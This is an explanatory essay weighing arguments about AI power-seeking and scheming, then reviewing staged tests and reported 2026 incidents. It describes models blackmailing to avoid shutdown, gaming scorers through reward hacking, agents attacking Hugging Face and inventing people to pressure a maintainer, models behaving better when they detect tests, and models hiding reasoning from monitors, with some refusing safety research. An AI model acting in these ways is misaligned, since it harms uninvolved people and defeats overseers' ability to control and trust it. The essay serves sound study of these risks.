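The third premise, instrumental convergence, comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took special care, since it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom extended the idea, arguing that whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually do better if it stays in existence, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology, gains resources and keeps its current goals. An AI that wanted to cure malaria would cure less of it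 if its developers retrained it to write advertisements, so it would have a reason to prevent the retraining.

Goals can therefore clash even when they look compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy is scarce, the two people will still compete for it.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. He imagined an agent that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet, along with everyone on it, into computing equipment. No existing system has the means to do this.

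### An agent with an off switch

Alex Turner and his colleagues described instrumental convergence mathematically. For example, suppose an agent can switch off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between outcomes B, C and D. Each outcome has a reward, a number for how much the agent values it, and the agent always chooses the outcome with the highest reward.

If we know nothing about the rewards for the four outcomes, we might draw them at random from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so switching off is best one time in four and staying on is best the other three. The agent is more likely to stay on because that leaves more outcomes available, not because it wants to survive. If there were 99 other outcomes instead of three, switching off would be best only one time in a hundred.

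The example also gives a way to measure power. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has switched off gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can choose the best of three outcomes gets 0.75. Turner and colleagues define the power of an agent in a situation s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted as well as possible, and E is the average over many possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, since the agent values reward at each step γ times as much as reward at the step before. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

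The rewards don't have to be random. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only six of these put the highest number on A. Turner and colleagues use this kind of shuffling to prove that, under certain conditions, if the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, the larger set is at least as good under at least half of the shufflings. They also show that in Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best for a patient agent to avoid the ghosts, even if the game's own score plays no part. This is because death leads only to a "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities.

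The agent's patience matters a great deal. Suppose B, C and D are two steps away, so an agent that stays on must first pass through a corridor. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare A with the corridor, and switching off would be best half the time.

None of this shows that trained models seek power. The theorem assumes agents that always find the best possible action in a finite world they can see completely, and neither condition holds for real models. Developers also don't choose rewards at random. If they reward obeying a shutdown request above everything else, switching off is always the best action. In the example, the agent can stay on without penalty, whereas a real system might have to deceive or fight someone to do so. Even within the theory, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which the move that leads to more power is best for only a third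 of randomly drawn goals. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later tried to make the mathematics more realistic in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by dropping the assumption that agents are optimal. They argue that a decision process only needs to be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal changes what it chooses. If someone can aim a process at any of several other outcomes as easily as at switching off, it will avoid switching off under most goals, even if it chooses rather badly. This result covers many more kinds of agent, but it still doesn't show which goal a real training process will produce.

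Turner has since become one of the sharper critics of how people use his work. The 2019 paper assumes that an agent trained with a reward will try to maximise that reward. Turner now thinks this is a mistake. In a passage quoted in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, he argues that reward has the effect of "chiseling cognition into the agent's network". It determines which habits of thought training strengthens, but the trained system need not pursue it. If he is right, knowing the best behaviour for a given reward tells us little about how a network trained on it will behave. Turner has written that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking. He still worries about people who deliberately build AI agents and set them to work on large projects.

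### The wish to dominate

Yann LeCun thinks the fear comes from confusing machines with animals. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate one another. According to a summary by Turing Post, the article also says that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the link between intelligence and the urge to dominate does not hold "even for humans", as quoted in *AI, domination, and moral character*.

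The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly complains that fears about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and argues that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" (quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords*, 2016). According to Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Pinker has also suggested that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. But this suggestion also projects human psychology onto machines.

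Pinker's remark about goals is close to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that goals are separate from intelligence. He finds this comforting, while Bostrom finds it alarming, and both have a point. If this is true, a clever machine wouldn't necessarily want to conquer people or care about them.

LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence does not include a desire for power, but instrumental convergence does not depend on one, as Stuart Russell pointed out in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. If a robot's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, its expected reward is 0.95. Disabling the switch raises that to 1. A robot that maximises its expected reward will therefore disable the switch, though it has no instinct for survival and no feelings about the person.

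LeCun replied that people would have to be very foolish to build such a robot without safeguards, and that they could put the safeguards into its objective. In the example, any penalty above 0.05 for touching the switch is enough to make the robot leave it alone. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on after it delivers the coffee.

But the robot could also lock the door behind it, or tell the person that the switch was broken, and a penalty for touching the switch would not prevent either. Russell, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, mocks people who say we can simply switch the machines off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". The designers would have to find a penalty that covered tricks they had not thought of. They would also have to get that penalty into the machine, and modern developers train a model and hope it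 learns the goals they intend, rather than writing those goals into it line by line.

### Learning the wrong goal

In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an AI learned to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the AI often ignored it and went right. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in training showed which goal the developers intended.

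Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem, as a reader points out in the discussion below Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The AI might instead have learned some bizarre rule that happened to fit the new examples, but it learned to look for the coin, which is good news about how networks learn. But the fix depended on somebody noticing the ambiguity, which is easy with a coin and much harder with a goal such as being helpful to people.

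An AI's values might also be good enough if they were only close to human ones. Grace points out that people's values differ, so an AI's values only have to fall within the range that most of us can live with. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out just one could ruin the future. For example, an AI that valued everything people do except variety might repeat a single perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that this is the kind of mistake people make when they write down values from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Networks that learn from examples make different mistakes, and the faces they generate almost always have noses.

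An important exception, Grace notes, is that an AI might realise it is in training and pretend to have the intended goal so that its developers will release it. Researchers call this scheming. The AI's real goal could then be almost anything, and good behaviour would not show that this goal was close to ours.

### Counting possible minds

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses an influential argument that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. On this argument, a model needs fairly specific goals to earn high marks honestly, while a schemer can have nearly any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to cooperate for now. There are therefore more possible schemers than possible honest models.

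Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. By the same reasoning, a neural network should memorise its training examples and learn nothing else, because there are far more ways to get new examples wrong than right. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers with up to four digits. The number of rules that get those 992 right, whatever they do with the rest, has more than 430 million digits. Hardly any of those rules would get even half of the remaining sums right, yet the network learned to add.

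Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist by deliberately training networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possible solutions gives no information about which one training will produce, and they put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

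Bertrand's paradox, an old probability puzzle, shows the problem with this counting, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) applies it to AI. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the line's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if the line is drawn at a right angle to a radius through a random point on it, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random from the whole disc. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process. For AI, the process is training, which nobody understands well enough to do the calculation. Turner's figure of one in four has the same limitation, because it comes from treating every assignment of rewards as equally likely.

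Defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of the network's internal parameters that lead to each kind of behaviour. Many more settings produce a simple rule than any particular complicated one, so this method correctly predicts that networks learn to add. A defender can then say that "have some goal or other, and play along" is also quite simple. One commenter who argues this way admits that deception takes extra computation, because a schemer must track both the truth and its story. He thinks this matters very little once an AI is powerful enough to deceive people easily.

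A network that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones, so anyone who tests it will notice, whereas a schemer passes the new examples too. The long record of networks doing well on new problems is therefore evidence that training produces good performance, which both an honest model and a schemer would show.

Belrose and Pope have some evidence about which behaviours training tends to produce. Networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue that it can get away with something. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because language models also learn that the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

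The 2026 post takes the more moderate view, which seems right, that counting is a reason to be unsure what an AI will want but not to be confident of disaster. It points out that of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody knows whether training favours goals that people could live with as reliably as evolution favours legs. Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect scheming, but putting the probability at 0.1 per cent would take other evidence.

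### How goal-directed is goal-directed?

People who talk about schemers assume that an AI has a goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that a network has a separate part that stores one. They think it learns many habits, which we summarise as a "goal".

The argument for danger works best for a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action leads to the best expected result on some fixed scale. Grace accepts that many such systems would aim to control more or less everything, but also argues that no physical system can really be one, because the calculations would be impossibly large. She calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser a "pseudo-agent".

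Pseudo-agents range from simple thermostats to systems that go to extremes to meet a goal. A cleverer thermostat might also open and close the windows. Near the extreme end, Grace imagines a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by rebuilding the house, buying research and running a vast mining empire. Nobody wants to buy a system like that. If such systems are hard to use without disaster, milder versions of the same problem will put customers off well before systems become that extreme. People often prefer employees who follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

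It is also unclear whether a system will drift towards the dangerous end by making itself more consistent. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. When it notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. She also notes that gathering resources only makes sense for a system with long-term goals. For example, someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time raising money for a better coach.

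Commercial pressure has pushed AI further towards agency than part of Grace's case allowed for. In 2022 she described how the world might look if the pressure towards agents turned out to be weak. Customers would mostly want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Since then, companies have competed to sell agents that work on their own for hours.

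However, she is right that nobody knows how far along the scale the danger begins. It could begin well short of a perfect maximiser. Human beings are pseudo-agents too, and Grace thinks we are close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The best-known recent version of the whole argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They believe any AI trained with methods like today's will end up with strange preferences that nobody chose and, once it is more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants and produced a species that likes ice cream, a taste no one could have predicted from the selection rule alone.

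They also think people will get only one try. Engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas then have to work the first time on a system that could.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack almost every part of this argument. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. They mainly object that the book relies on parables and offers no testable theory. If the book were right, they say, we would most naturally expect AIs to plot to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch one doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a friendly manner is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any evidence this way. They compare it to suspecting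 that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office, which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

The cookie comparison assumes too much. We trust the coworker because long experience of people has taught us that few are poisoners, and nobody has similar experience of superhuman AI. A weak system with hostile aims would also gain nothing by attacking now, so both sides should expect no attacks at this stage.

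Still, the objection weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument somewhat. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They say these look just like what their theory predicts. If so, good behaviour must count against the theory at least a little, by a rule of probability that Yudkowsky has taught for years. For example, someone might think the theory is 50 per cent likely, and expect to see blackmail 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. Seeing blackmail should then raise their confidence in the theory to 67 per cent, and not seeing it should lower their confidence to 36 per cent. Because companies train for good behaviour, Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that it is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, but not that it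 is no evidence.

The book's main prediction is also not quite "unfalsifiable", because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and everyone survived. But nobody can safely run that test. The optimists' prediction that developers will be able to keep fixing problems all the way up to superintelligence can't be safely tested either, although it at least extends a pattern people have already seen.

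### Human drives, genomes and second chances

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the bad behaviour on the list is human rather than alien. When the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", it was imitating a real person. People also blackmail and flatter, and the models rarely behave this way. Yudkowsky and Soares seem happy for people to become much more intelligent, so they should not object to superintelligent machines that are morally similar to people.

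This is a good reply to the claim that AI has alien motives, but it isn't very reassuring. People with great, unchecked power have often done terrible things. An AI could also make a million copies of itself overnight, which an enhanced human can't do.

Their criticism of the comparison with evolution is stronger. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information, while an adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. Most of what a person learns never passes through the genome. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every one of a network's parameters directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like how a child learns. If you bring up a child in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably think so too.

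The comparison with evolution can't show on its own that training goes wrong. The coin experiment is harder to dismiss. An AI trained to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level learned to go right instead, even though gradient descent directly adjusted every parameter. That control helps only when the training examples distinguish the goal developers want from the goals they don't.

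Barnett and colleagues question whether people will have only one try, because they expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare such AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. During that period people could find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who raise dragons, which will join together to burn their owners once they are big enough, no matter how slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reasonably answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

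People disagree about what developers learn from fixing weak AI systems. Years of repairs will be valuable if weak models misbehave for the same reasons that strong ones would. But if training mainly teaches a model not to misbehave where people can see it, the repairs will improve the model's record without making strong models safer. It also matters how long the period between weak and strong systems lasts, which could be decades if AI improves slowly or months if AI soon does most of the research.

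### What each side expects to see

The two sides make similar predictions about how weak systems will behave, which is partly why the argument has lasted so long. Their predictions differ more as systems become more capable.

| | Systems like today's | Much more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Mostly helpful behaviour, with strange and harmful exceptions | Preferences nobody intended, and human extinction as a side effect |
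| Barnett and colleagues | Rare, human-like faults that decline from one version to the next | Worse cases of familiar faults, such as flattery and cheating on tasks, with time to correct them |
| Belrose and Pope | Behaviour that follows patterns in the training data | Almost no scheming unless someone trains for it |
| Grace, if her doubts are right | Systems that pursue tasks without trying to control everything | Systems whose aims are hard to tell from a person's, and few shocking plans |

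The most useful evidence would come from the circumstances in which a model misbehaves. If its faults are bad habits learned from human writing, they should appear whether or not there are signs of monitoring. A model with hidden aims should misbehave less when it is observed and more when it has a real chance of going undetected. It should also become harder to catch as it becomes more capable, even while its test scores improve.

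Tests of this kind are better at confirming the fear than at removing it. They can expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is looking, but consistent good behaviour may mean either that the model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test.

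## What have tests and real incidents shown so far?

Researchers have been testing whether models misbehave in staged situations since at least 2023. In the summer of 2026, agents also misbehaved in situations that nobody had staged, and some broke into real companies' computers. These incidents are more realistic than the experiments but harder to interpret, because researchers control what the model sees in an experiment, while investigators had to work out the causes of the incidents afterwards.

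### Staged temptations

For its study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic stress-tested 16 models in scenarios such as one where the model managed email at an invented company. From the messages, the model could work out that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), which reviews the experiment, gives blackmail rates of 79 to 96 per cent for leading models from five developers. Some of the other models resorted to blackmail much less often. Models often blackmailed even when the researchers had explicitly forbidden it.

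In one version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, tests will make them look safer than they are.

In a follow-up experiment by a researcher named Gomez, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 made threats even when nothing endangered them or their goals, so a wish to survive can't fully explain the blackmail. Perhaps they were just continuing the story, since thriller readers expect a secret affair to lead to blackmail.

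For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained two OpenAI models to read a set of principles against covert action and reason about them before acting. On 26 kinds of test not used in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably in a test. The researchers showed that this awareness itself makes covert action less likely, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

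### Washoe, Nim and GPT-4

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The most famous ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Such stories thrilled researchers until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. The recordings showed that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it, and Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of demands for an orange.

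Summerfield and colleagues think the research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes. In a well-known story from 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, or that the researcher did the browsing because the model couldn't.

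Their second complaint is about missing control conditions. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, found that they did, and warned governments about "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. But the models may just have been following instructions. Another study reported that models hack the game when losing at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the board positions in 74 per cent of games. However, the study's definition of hacking also included merely unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

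They also object to wording that assumes intent, such as "pretending" or "willing to". They compare a model to an actor, since you learn little about how he behaves at home by watching him play a gangster. And they suspect that results often seem alarming largely because of a sinister cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver when it learns that another is better. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity, although it has the same structure as a model wavering between finishing its task and shutting down.

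These criticisms seriously weaken any claim about how often models would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the blackmail story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. A rate of 96 per cent under those conditions is almost no guide to the rate in an office. The comparison with an actor is less convincing once a model has real tools, because the emails sent by an agent with access to a mailbox are real whichever character it is playing.

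### Repeating the experiments

*SchemeArena* (2026) tries to improve on earlier tests by changing one condition at a time, so that each condition's effect can be distinguished from the effect of a dramatic scenario. It measures a model's tendency to scheme separately from its ability to scheme with guidance, and it checks whether a model that reasons about scheming also acts on that reasoning. The same program simulates the files and tools for every model, which makes the comparison fairer. But the models tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much weaker than those involved in the incidents of 2026.

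*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran Anthropic's blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage to test whether a new way of prompting models would make them behave better. It was impossible to tell, because the models hardly misbehaved in the first place. Every model clearly refused the espionage. Some answers to the blackmail scenario hit the length limit, but the text up to that point was a refusal.

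Some of this is probably real progress. But Anthropic published its scenarios in 2025, and newspapers around the world described them, so newer models may have read about them during training, which could also improve their results. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

AISI has also tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage in an early round with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, but they did so openly, citing concerns such as the direction of the work. Both could also tell a test from real use when asked. In a later, larger set of 297 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued sabotage. AISI advises caution about these results because models are getting better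 at recognising tests and the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the trouble to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The test's designers estimated that between 30 and 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the permitted way, which they had not intended.

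OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

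The investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

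The scorer was the program that would mark the agents' work. The agents had read a research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way. Hundreds of them attacked a company partly to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI had not actually set up.

No more than a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack. But 533 agents were already active on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of those took part. A model's rate of misbehaviour can evidently depend heavily on its situation, including what other agents are doing.

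Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part. Another considered emailing a real researcher to ask for data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. In most cases, though, such doubts did not change what the agents did. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

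Some of this fits instrumental convergence, since the agents collected passwords and computing resources that would be useful for almost any purpose. Their attitude to their own survival fits less well, since several ran experiments that they expected to end their own run or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. METR also found very little sign that agents were trying to hide from people, rather than from automated checks. They seem to have gone to extremes to get a good mark, without any further plan against humans.

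METR has doubts about this picture. It used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and METR says it might not have noticed if they had lied. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation would cover and could remove confidential details, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was left out except where noted in the report.

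### The other incidents of 2026

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It had invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour and has found no resulting harm.

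AISI had run this cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs agents went beyond the task, committing 19 unsanctioned acts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 committed 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models committed none in 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is high, but the nine runs were not independent, because one agent had left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

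Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. This partly answers the complaint by Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the same institute, that researchers tend to write deception into their test scenarios. However, in a number of runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the rules. In other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not yet know whether or when the agents realised they were dealing with real people.

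On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

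In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

AISI, a government institute with no model to sell, reported an embarrassing failure of its own. That is hard to explain if the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the models are, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted some commentators had wondered.

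### Badly behaved agents or badly built fences?

Yann LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, quotes his explanation that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". (A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely.)

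He has a good case about the security. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised a second alert on 27 June, about agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. AISI had no system to monitor its agents' online activity in real time.

His claim about what the agents had been asked to do is much weaker. The instructions in OpenAI's test told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, then did it anyway. A leaky sandbox doesn't explain the AISI incident either, because no agent there escaped from one. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but hadn't foreseen how they would use it.

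An essay in the Breakthrough Journal makes the sceptical case more carefully. Its two writers, who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, attribute the behaviour to training, which rewarded undetected cheating and so taught the models to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave the models impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox. The writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in any commercial model with reasonable safeguards. They compare the tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which push a design to extremes to find where it fails.

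Training probably explains the behaviour. The programmer Willison (2026) also suspects the key fact is that it arose while OpenAI was training a new model with rewards for results. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, as a common problem. It adds that persistence is valuable in an agent but can amplify misalignment.

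But this explanation still leaves reason to worry about alignment, because training that produces habits the developer didn't want is what researchers mean by an alignment failure. Such habits can also extend beyond the tasks in which models learned them. In a 2025 experiment that the Hofstadter-Mobius paper describes, models learned to exploit loopholes in coding exercises and then misbehaved in quite different ways, including by sabotaging safety research.

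The Breakthrough writers also call misalignment incoherent, because people apply the term both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions. This objection confuses the user's intentions with the developer's. In the first case the model obeys its user against its developer's intentions, and in the second it goes against both. Developers have to decide whose intentions come first, but it is still coherent to say that a model has violated those intentions.

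Their point about commercial models holds, except that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The filters therefore make customers safer than the incident suggests, but the underlying model has the same tendencies. Developers also use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

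Both readings of the incidents are partly true. Training and impossible tasks led the agents to try to reach other people's computers, and poor containment let them succeed. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

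Investigators may never establish precisely how much each cause contributed. The Decoder reports that METR would like outside researchers to be able to rerun the models after an incident like this, and even retrain them without parts of the training data to find out which parts produced the behaviour. In this case, OpenAI has deactivated the main model and blocked its own researchers from using it.

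### Repairs and risk ratings

Developers have often reduced a fault once they knew about it, as Apollo and OpenAI did with covert actions. AI may soon do much of this work. Anthropic has reported that AI agents it used as automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. If AI can do such research well, safety work could grow along with models' abilities, and fixes would be less likely to fall behind.

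It is hard to know when to trust safety research done by AI. METR found that one of its AI assistants had described an agent's use of stolen passwords without making clear that the act was malicious. METR had no specific evidence that the assistant did this on purpose, and accidental omissions are easier to deal with than deliberate ones. But researchers save much less time if they have to check every line of an AI's work. Checking also gets harder as the work becomes more advanced, unless researchers can find problems whose solutions are easy to test.

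Anthropic's own risk assessments have been fairly reassuring. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low, while noting that the model sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, which it did not think posed a significant risk at the model's level of ability. But it said the same standard of care would be inadequate for more capable models.

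A company has an interest in rating its own product well, but one that wanted only to reassure would probably not have published the list of errors. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July do not contradict the rating, because they involved other models and were nowhere near catastrophic. But they show that the warning about more capable models was reasonable.

The harm so far has been limited. Hugging Face lost private data and code, and AISI found no real damage from its own incident. People stopped the worst of what AISI's agents attempted. But AISI says that several cases were close calls, and that the outcome depended on an alert human rather than any reliable technical barrier.

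### From these systems to much stronger ones

The incidents show that capable agents sometimes pursue a task by unauthorised means that harm uninvolved people, even when nobody has written a scenario to tempt them. LeCun and the Breakthrough writers dispute why this happened and how much it matters, but not that it happened.

Good behaviour is harder to establish. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, the chance of passing 300 tests is about 5 per cent. So 300 clean results don't quite rule out a model that misbehaves once in every hundred attempts, and a company that ran such a model a million times a day could expect about ten thousand failures daily. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't distinguish tests from real use.

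No experiment has shown that today's models have goals beyond their tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so to get a passing mark. This is reassuring for anyone who fears a machine plotting to rule the world, but a far more capable system that pursued a mark in the same way could do far more damage in the process.

Much of what investigators know about models' motives comes from the reasoning that models write down, and this evidence may become less reliable. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well this text reflects what a model is computing. In one experiment, models often changed their answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint. In other cases, developers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models learned to leave out the incriminating parts. The agents in July wrote openly about breaking the rules.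 If a stronger model didn't, it might be behaving better, or it might only be leaving its rule-breaking out of its written reasoning.

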